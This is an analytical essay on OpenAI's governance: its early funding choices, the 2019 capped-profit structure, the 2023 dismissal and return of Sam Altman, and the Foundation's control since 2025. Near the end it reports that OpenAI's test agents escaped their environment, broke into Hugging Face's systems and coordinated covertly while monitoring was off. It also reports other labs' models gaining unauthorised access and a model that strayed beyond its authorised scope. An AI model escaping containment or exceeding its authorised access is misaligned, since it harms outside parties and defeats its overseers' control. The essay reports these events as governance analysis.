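OpenAI needed these sums because of its founders' ambition, not because shareholders demanded it. The first item on Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed was to "have the best AI results each year". A charity that studied only smaller models, or worked only on safety, could have operated on its donations for much longer.

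It is less clear how much OpenAI could have raised in donations. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Four months later Brockman wrote that the people they had approached had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". In a 2023 interview quoted by Hedley and colleagues, Altman said that OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit".

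Relying on donors also gave Musk a great deal of power. He supplied up to a third of the money and, by OpenAI's account, withheld his funding during the 2017 negotiations, so LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had to cover salaries. Mozilla depends on Google in a similar way, but under a contract.

### The alternatives

The founders considered at least six ways to pay for computing power.

| Option | Period | Attraction | What happened |
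| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A for-profit company led by Musk | Mid-2017 | A hoped-for first round of $200 million to $1 billion | The other founders refused to give him control |
| Merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up | Mid-2017 | Exclusive access to faster chips | No merger followed |
| A bigger appeal to donors | Late 2017 | OpenAI could stay a charity | It promised too little for the planned hardware |
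| An initial coin offering, or public sale of digital tokens | January 2018 | Money without ordinary shares | Safety staff worried about side effects, and Musk expected a "massive loss of credibility" |
| Joining Tesla, Musk's car company | Early 2018 | A budget of $1 billion at once, by OpenAI's account | Staff did not want to work there |
| Investment with a cap on returns | From March 2018 | Large corporations were interested | It became the 2019 structure |

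The 2017 for-profit plan collapsed over control rights, not profit. In a December 2024 post, OpenAI (2024) says Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control and the post of chief executive, and had a public benefit corporation registered for the purpose. OpenAI was in litigation with Musk when it published this account, but the emails support much of it. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", adding that this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever objected that the plan would let Musk control AGI if he chose to.

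In the same message they admitted that they had "allowed the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" to drive their decisions. They were still running a charity, but the prospect of converting it was enough to create a financial incentive. Glaeser and Shleifer assume in their argument for non-profits that this does not happen.

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla, warned in January 2018 that building a product would "steal focus from AI research" and that investors might push OpenAI in the wrong directions. But he also thought OpenAI could not compete with Google on its existing funding, and that publishing its research in the meantime might just help Google. He recommended that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla for funding.

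In March 2018 Shivon Zilis, who was keeping Musk informed, reported that four or five large corporations seemed willing to accept returns capped at 50 times their investment "just for access reasons". Weiss had this type of investor in mind when he doubted that caps would do much.

### How the 2019 structure worked

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. The charity was the general partner, which runs the business, and the investors and employees were limited partners, who share in the profit without running it. Most of the staff, about 100 people, now worked for the partnership.

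The charity's board therefore controlled the company, and the company's first duty was to the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came ahead of their financial stake. Under the operating agreement, as quoted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025), the mission was to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". An investor who complained that the board had delayed a profitable model would have had a weak case.

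To keep the board independent, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including payouts. The first board had three employees and five outsiders, including Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors. Altman later told Musk that he held no equity and that the board could cancel everyone's equity if safety required it.

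These rules did little about the "superstakeholders" described in *Amoral Drift*. OpenAI adopted the structure partly to attract employees with "startup-like equity". Researchers who had once taken their bonuses in SpaceX shares could now own a stake in the lab whose releases they worked on. This ended the separation between pay and research that Altman had wanted in 2015.

### What the profit cap did

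Each investor negotiated a limit on returns, and the charity would receive anything above it. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. One who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion, so if that stake earned $150 billion, the charity would get the other $50 billion.

A hundredfold return is a gain of about 58% a year over ten years, or about 26% a year over twenty. Few investments do that well, so the charity would gain from the cap only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The founders thought it could, and expected a successful OpenAI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff.

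OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was not part of the first round and declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. Microsoft's maximum return may therefore not have been the $100 billion in the example.

In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explained that the cap also removed the incentive to capture value without limit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The cap has that effect only when investors are near it. With a cap of 100 times the original investment, an investor who has made 5 times their money gains as much from each extra dollar of value as an ordinary shareholder. Musk complained in October 2022 that OpenAI was worth $20 billion. At that valuation, ignoring later share issues, an early investor would have reached the cap only if they had bought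 in when the whole company was worth $200 million or less. The cap can therefore have had little effect on how investors viewed any release between 2019 and 2022.

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap on investors' returns from 100 times their investment to 1,000. Little in law would have stopped it beyond the judgment of the directors without a stake and the attorneys general who oversee charities. A later rule change would reportedly have raised the cap by 20% a year from 2025, taking it past 1,000 in about thirteen years, but OpenAI abolished the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

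### Before and after on the five priorities

| Priority | Charity, to February 2019 | Capped-profit company, March 2019 to 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of release | Held back the full GPT-2 | Finished releasing GPT-2; opened GPT-3 to selected customers two weeks after describing it; opened ChatGPT to anyone |
| Safety work | A safety team, with no published share of the budget | Safety as one of three main areas, with no published share of the budget |
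| Openness | Published most research, with code and tools | Still published papers, but kept the weights of GPT-3 and its successors |
| Products | None for sale | Licences to Microsoft and paid access for developers |
| Willingness to stop | Promised to stop and assist a safer rival | Kept the promise in the Charter and never invoked it |

The charity's own expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019 because OpenAI had moved its research and most of its staff into the partnership, whose spending did not appear as the charity's own. Outsiders therefore lost a yearly public account of what the lab spent. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2019 lists the creation of the partnership among the charity's accomplishments and attributes about $2 million of spending to that programme.

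Gifts to the charity also nearly stopped. Its revenue was $3.5 million in 2020 and less than $12,000 in 2021, a steeper fall than Glaeser and Shleifer's model predicts when a non-profit finds other income. This left the charity with little money to supervise a fast-growing company. Even in 2024 its expenses were only $7.8 million, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, while investors valued the company at $157 billion.

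Safety work is the hardest of the five to compare. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a method for training a system on people's judgments of its behaviour, as a way to make AI do what people want. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn GPT-3 into a model that followed instructions, and then to build ChatGPT. A count of OpenAI's safety staff would therefore depend on whether this work is classed as safety research or commercial product development.

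### Profit, computing costs, misuse or competition

Computing costs explain the decision to take investors better than personal profit does, and there is no sign that fear of misuse influenced it. The founders were discussing hardware costs almost two years before they set up the partnership, and they turned down Musk's for-profit plan although it could have made them rich. Brockman and Sutskever's confession shows that money also mattered to them, and higher pay for staff was a stated aim.

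But computing was expensive because OpenAI wanted to keep up with Google. After Microsoft invested, OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. If OpenAI had been rushing only because it lacked money, it might have slowed down instead. This isn't a clean test, because Microsoft's money came with obligations that a gift would not have carried. But it fits the 2017 emails, which show that OpenAI was already planning to race while it was still a charity.

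OpenAI also began moving towards licensing before any investor could have publicly demanded it. Altman sent Musk a draft of the March 2019 announcement in which OpenAI said it was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing". OpenAI left this out of the published version and said it was focusing exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". Four months later, Brockman told Fortune that licensing would pay for building AGI and that OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against its mission. In June 2020 OpenAI began selling developers access to GPT-3, and that September it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model.

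When OpenAI opened its paid service for GPT-3, it gave three plausible reasons for not releasing the model's weights: sales would help fund its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off customers who misused the service. OpenAI had also feared misuse of GPT-2, but it had nothing to sell then, and it released the full model after nine months. It had still not released GPT-3's weights at the end of 2022. By then other groups had published models of about the same size, so withholding the weights did less to prevent misuse than it had in 2020. The weights were still worth money, which could explain the decision, but GPT-3 was also more capable than GPT-2, so the risk may have looked greater.

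Competition may have mattered as much as revenue in making OpenAI less open. Karpathy's point that open research helps Google for free applies to a charity as much as to a company, and Sutskever had proposed growing secrecy in 2016, when OpenAI had no investors. The mission statement changed slowly. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2019), its return for 2017, still contained the promise to "openly share our plans", although an officer signed it the day after OpenAI announced the partnership. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that by 2024 the statement was a single sentence that mentioned neither openness nor safety.

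OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free of charge. It cost money to run and carried no advertising, so quick profit is a poor explanation for the release. Journalists later reported that managers had rushed the release because they feared a rival would launch a chatbot first. OpenAI also argued that society adapts better if it meets new AI systems gradually, a view that favours early release whatever a developer's legal form. OpenAI released its chatbot before Google did, even though a charity's board controlled OpenAI and Google was an ordinary company with far more to gain from AI. Google had built a similar chatbot but was holding it back, partly to protect its reputation.

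OpenAI never publicly used the Charter's promise to stand aside in these years, and there is no public record of the board halting a release or a training run. That record doesn't show whether the board approved of what the managers were doing or was too weak to stop them. The board first clashed publicly with them in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman.

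## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then reinstated him within a week. The dismissal is the clearest case of a charity's board using its legal power against the commercial interests of a leading AI company. Under the 2019 structure, the board didn't need investors' permission to dismiss him.

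Much of the evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, the judge dismissed his claims because he had sued too late, so the court never decided whether the directors were right to remove Altman. Several witnesses had a lot at stake. Altman was a defendant. Sutskever, the chief scientist who turned against him, still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, had since founded her own AI start-up.

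### From dismissal to reinstatement

Three of the board's six members, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

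The board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was dismissed. OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but gave no example. The board also removed Brockman as chairman. It expected him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit and found that Microsoft learned of the dismissal 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, although it was OpenAI's largest investor.

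On Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers prepared a new subsidiary for Altman and anyone who followed him. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later confirmed that hiring the whole team would have cost about $25 billion, including the pay and shares the team stood to lose. That weekend, OpenAI's directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues", as Fortune (2023) reported.

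On Monday, employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reports that more than 500 of about 700 employees, or over 70%, had signed by late that morning. Field gives a later count of more than 750, so the workforce must have been larger than 700. The final share is uncertain, but probably nearly everyone signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although he had voted for the dismissal and the letter called for his resignation.

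The employees were also waiting to sell some of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, which had offered a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The deal was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet paid. Shontell thought it would almost certainly fail unless Altman came back.

On Tuesday, Altman texted Microsoft's executives about possible new directors. Nadella and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, rejected some candidates outright. Altman then proposed D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft's president considered Summers "too risky", but Altman was willing to accept him. That night OpenAI announced Altman's return with this new board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. Altman also accepted that he and Brockman would no longer be directors and that Taylor would oversee an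 investigation into the dismissal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the board controlled

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, the law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) note that the board could act, and briefly did act, in ways that threatened the company's existence.

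Whether anyone used this right depended on who happened to be a director. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces parts of Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025, before the trial. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened only after several directors had left in quick succession.

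The directors could replace the chief executive on their own, but they would probably have needed Microsoft's consent to merge with Anthropic. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it approval rights over mergers, dissolution and changes to OpenAI's structure. The merger talks ended before anyone tested this. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles, though he didn't know what they were.

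The board had no legal authority to keep OpenAI's staff or computing power. Microsoft supplied the computing power and had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so if it had also hired the staff, it could have continued much of the work without the charity. The messages that GeekWire describes do not suggest that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and its offer to hire everyone put enough pressure on the board without such a threat.

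### Staff equity as a limit on the charity

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" because it made the employees' threats much more credible, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Suppose, as an invented example, that an employee would lose $4 million in shares by quitting, and thinks OpenAI has a 70% chance of keeping its value without Altman and a 30% chance of becoming worthless. Leaving salaries aside, staying is worth $2.8 million on average and quitting is worth nothing, so the threat to quit is a bluff. If Microsoft promises to replace the shares in full, quitting is worth $4 million, and the employee gains by leaving even if OpenAI has a 95% chance of keeping its value. Each colleague who leaves also lowers OpenAI's chances, which makes staying worth less.

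Microsoft's $25 billion comes to about $33 million for each of the roughly 750 people who signed the letter, although senior staff would presumably have received far more than junior staff. It was also almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and the charity had nothing comparable to offer people for staying.

The planned share sale gave employees another reason to want Altman back. If the buyers had been willing to go ahead without him, the sale might have helped the board by giving staff a reason to stay until the money arrived. But the board could not make outside investors buy shares at an $86 billion valuation in a company they no longer believed in.

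Weiss argued that public-spirited stewards will give in to an investor's threat unless they would rather see the company close. Toner may have had that preference. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Sutskever, who disagreed with her, recalled her replying, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission. Microsoft's offer weakened her argument, because if OpenAI had been destroyed, the same people would have continued its work at an ordinary company with no charity controlling it.

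On this account, the structure failed because it gave the charity legal control while letting employees and a supplier acquire large stakes in the company's commercial success. *Amoral Drift* calls these groups "superstakeholders". Fortune (2023) concluded more bluntly, the day after Altman's return, that it "looks like the money won". The same problem could arise at Anthropic despite its trustees, because its employees own shares.

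Money was not the only reason for the revolt. Before Microsoft announced its offer, employees were already telling Altman and Brockman that they would resign, and some had left on Friday. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own equity. Employees may have been loyal to Altman, or have thought that OpenAI would do worse research without him. A charity that had never issued shares could also lose its staff to a popular leader with a rich backer.

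### A badly prepared dismissal

Others blame the directors more than the structure. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he couldn't get a clear explanation from the board and suspected jealousy had played a part, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He was not neutral, since Microsoft had billions of dollars at risk and he wanted Altman back. But Sutskever also thought the process had been rushed, because the board was inexperienced.

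Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people involved. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from a colleague, and he never asked the colleague. Lopatto (2026), reporting on Toner's testimony, says that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side and that the board didn't look at their personnel files.

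The directors had a reason for secrecy. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought that if Altman knew about the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". An open inquiry might have failed before it reached a vote. But secrecy also left the board with no allies ready when it announced its decision. It gave Murati less than a day's notice that she would be running the company, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

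The directors' public explanation was so vague that it gave little information even to employees who might have agreed with them. A fuller explanation would have had to use Murati's evidence, and she didn't want to defend the decision. Toner complained that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a better justification.

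If poor communication was the main problem, the people who already knew the board's reasons should have been the most likely to support the board. Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence, yet both signed the letter against the board by Monday. Both feared that OpenAI would collapse, which fits the structural explanation better. But their choices don't show how the other 750 would have reacted. Some of them might have stayed if the board had published specific examples on Friday, before so many of their colleagues had committed to leaving.

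### Was the dispute about safety?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In a summary published in March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found that the old board acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the investigation, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

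If the firm was right, the episode provides little evidence of how a charity would choose between safety and profit. Some of the testimony supports the firm's view. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but said her concerns were "completely management related". Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings" (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

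Several of Altman's alleged failures of candour concerned releases and safety checks. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Altman replied that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about that release. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign for the directors. It also reports McCauley's concern that Altman was not open enough with the board for its unusual structure to work.

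Outside directors at a company like OpenAI depend on the chief executive to tell them about planned releases and missed tests, so they can't supervise safety if they don't trust him to be candid. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", as quoted in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

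Commercial pressure was also part of the background. Murati noted in 2022 that the most-cited goal inside OpenAI was $100 million in revenue, and she testified that Altman had called it important for securing Microsoft's next investment. In her notes she complained of a "do-everything and do it fast" approach. But no director is on record as asking OpenAI to give up revenue or withdraw a product that weekend, so this pressure doesn't show that the dismissal was a vote against profit.

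The board's defeat would matter for safety even if the original dispute had nothing to do with safety. Any later director who considered removing Altman would know that the staff and Microsoft had reversed his dismissal within days. The new directors also had different backgrounds from the three who left. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor pointed out that the outgoing board had formally appointed its successors, but it did so while most of the workforce was threatening to leave.

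A board might still find it easier to halt a dangerous model than to dismiss a popular chief executive. A delay of a few months would harm employees much less than the collapse of the company, and some researchers would probably support it if they saw the test results. The directors in 2023 did not try to stop a release, so their failure to keep Altman out doesn't show that they would have failed at that.

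## The OpenAI Foundation's control over a for-profit OpenAI since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's charity became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company, though with less power than before. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the charity, agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI made 20 commitments. Their agreements with OpenAI set out most of what the Foundation can now do.

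OpenAI had first proposed a much greater separation between the charity and the business. Under its December 2024 plan, the new company would run the business while the charity funded work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the campaigners behind that year's open letter, compares the old structure, the proposal and the outcome.

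| | Capped-profit structure, 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charity's control of the company | Ran the whole business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors |
| Mission comes before profit | In every decision | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Charity's financial claim | About 2%, plus everything above investors' caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
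| Attorneys general can oversee | The whole business, through the charity | Very little of it | The Foundation's powers and the 20 commitments |

### What the Foundation kept

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, they would need about 90% of the other votes (66.7 divided by 74), and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

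The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. But the Foundation's control depends on its own directors wanting to keep it, because they can give up its Class N shares. The Foundation would presumably have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice, since giving up the shares would amount to a change of control.

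In most decisions, the company's directors balance profit against the public benefit, as the directors of any PBC do. In safety and security decisions, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". On paper, this is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who balance three sets of interests.

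The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety and security decision, which OpenAI has not publicly defined. Not For Private Gain said the rule should have explicitly covered lobbying. Product launch dates are also a doubtful case, because managers could treat them as commercial decisions until a tester objects.

The Foundation's strongest power belongs to its board's Safety and Security Committee. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. OpenAI has not published the contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

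### What the Foundation gave up

Until 2025 the charity could in principle refuse a product or a partner for any reason connected with its mission. On matters other than safety and security, it now has to act mainly through the directors it appoints. It also gave up its special authority over AGI. Microsoft's licence no longer excludes AGI technology, an exclusion that would have let the charity keep AGI off the market if it thought that best for humanity.

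The charity's largest financial loss was its claon on all returns above the profit cap. In exchange, it got a much larger ordinary stake. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes.

OpenAI has not disclosed the caps that applied in 2025, so the table below uses an invented cap for the old structure. Under that cap, the charity would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion of returns and 100% of any returns above that.

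| Total returns ($ billion) | Charity's share under the old structure ($ billion) | Foundation's share at 26% ($ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 10 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 260 |
| 1,500 | 520 | 390 |
| 5,000 | 4,020 | 1,300 |

If OpenAI were worth about $1.3 trillion, the Foundation would receive the same amount from its new stake as it would have under the old profit cap. Below that value, the new stake gives it more. At $5 trillion, it would receive less than a third of what it would have under the cap, although its right to more shares would narrow the gap.

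The trade also increased the charity's gain from ordinary commercial success. In this example, each extra dollar of returns below $1 trillion used to bring the charity 2 cents and now brings it 26 cents. The Foundation therefore has a stronger reason than before to want OpenAI to make money in the near future.

Fortune (2026) found that the one-sentence mission in the charity's tax return also no longer contained the word "safely". The OpenAI Foundation now describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The change in wording has limited legal effect, because the California agreement binds both organisations to the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged. The company's own certificate also contains the rule about safety decisions.

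Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University quoted in Fortune, still expects that holding the two boards accountable for safety will be hard, because neither organisation's mission mentions it. His objection applies even to the rule that directors consider only the mission, because a director following that rule could argue for releasing a model early so that humanity benefits from it sooner.

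### The Foundation's own money

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). This consisted of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.

If both parts lost 10% of their value, the Foundation would lose $16.7 billion. In March 2026 it announced that it would give away at least $1 billion over the following year. The loss would be more than sixteen times that minimum.

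The charity had far less to lose when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023. A 2% stake at the $86 billion valuation then under discussion was worth about $1.7 billion, and a 10% fall would have cost the charity about $170 million. Leaving aside its claim on profits above the cap, the charity now has roughly a hundred times as much at risk. The value of its stake has probably risen since 2025. A funding round under way in November 2026 valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Mint's *OpenAI had ‘rough’ first half of year before coding takeoff, Brockman Says*. New investors may have reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22%, which would be worth about $275 billion at that price.

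No director can personally keep this money, but directors may want to spend it on curing diseases. The ban on considering shareholders' interests appears to cover the Foundation's interests too, since the Foundation is a shareholder. A director could get around the ban by arguing that the money pays for research that benefits humanity, so losing it would harm the mission. The published agreements do not clearly rule out that argument.

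However, the Foundation needs only about 15% of its $167 billion fortune to keep its promises. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work on reducing AI's risks, without saying when it would spend the money. Even if OpenAI lost five-sixths of its value, the Foundation could meet these commitments, provided it could sell its shares. A director who only wanted to fund them would therefore have little financial reason to resist a costly delay, but one who wanted to run the largest foundation in the world would have a strong reason, much like the prestige motive that Newhouse saw in hospitals.

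The Foundation's warrant could also encourage haste. It gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. Not For Private Gain warned that this might bias the SSC towards releasing models quickly. The effect is probably small for most decisions, because a delay of a few months matters little over fifteen years unless a competitor uses it to take the lead. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth about five times as much as the warrant and lose value immediately when investors expect lower profits.

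The Foundation's programme grants grew from about $2.6 million in 2023, according to OpenAI's tax return for that year, to about $41 million in 2025. One award made up nearly all of the 2025 total. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called it OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment so far, though still a small fraction of the Foundation's stake in the company. The same fund gave another $9.5 million in June 2026 and planned to give $50 million more later in the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

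Even $1 billion is only about 0.6% of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. A private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion here. The OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, and Aprill explains why in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. A payout rule might have made the Foundation a more independent overseer, because it would have had to sell shares every year and less of its wealth would have depended on OpenAI's next release.

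### The Safety and Security Committee's record

Kolter gave the clearest account of the SSC's work when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", he said (quoted in Not For Private Gain, 2026). He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

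There is no public record of the charity's board halting a release between 2019 and 2022, so the two delays are evidence that the power is more than a formality. But it is hard to say what they show about the new structure. The quoted testimony does not date them, and the SSC already had its powers in September 2024, so they may have happened before the restructuring. It is also unclear how long they lasted. Managers might readily accept a week's wait for a test report, which does OpenAI little harm, but fight a three-month hold on a finished model, which could lose it customers.

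The committee works alongside the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated these rules since April 2025, although they were due for review at least once a year. The rules did not mention the committee's power to overrule the risk thresholds. They also lacked detailed safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the highest risk level, because OpenAI had planned to write those before any model reached that level. OpenAI had still not updated the rules when it judged that its forthcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking capabilities. On 18 August it said it would update them and adopt new safeguards.

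In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the first. For example, it leaves out the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million per violation of the newer rules. OpenAI may still follow the stricter ones, but it faces less legal risk in California if it does not. A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

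### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. It later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI.

OpenAI's staff had already noticed in May that agents were communicating when they were supposed to be working separately. On 27 June a response team linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later. The software that normally monitors the agents' reasoning was not running during these tests.

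These were all safety and security decisions, but the public agreements impose the duty to consider only the mission on the company's directors and the members of the SSC, not on an engineer deciding whether to stop a test. A board can influence such decisions only indirectly, by choosing managers, setting rules and insisting on hearing about problems early.

Outsiders don't know whether the SSC had heard about the earlier problems or had any part in the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident. If managers didn't understand what was happening, they could hardly have warned the committee, and the failure was mostly one of detection. If they understood but kept the warnings from the committee, it was a failure of governance much like the one the old board complained of in 2023.

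The agreements specifically allow the committee to halt a release, but this power, its best known, may also have been of little use because the agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. The committee's broader right to approve actions on safety and security might cover such tests, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the contract.

Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these, partly because so many agents coordinated with one another. That labs with very different owners made broadly similar mistakes suggests that a charity's control gave little protection against this kind of accident, although there are too few cases to tell whether it reduced or worsened the damage.

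### Training pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times that summer and autumn. In August it paused training and testing of Astra that did not meet stricter security standards, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), in The Free Press Journal, summarises an essay in which OpenAI says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. At the end of September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

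These are the strongest signs so far that OpenAI will give up time and revenue for safety, and they came while it was raising money. OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but by November it had raised less than half that amount and was accepting a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation's 22% stake is worth about $33 billion less at the lower valuation. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Mint carried, blamed investors' nervousness about AI in general, so the shortfall and lower valuation should not be attributed to the pauses.

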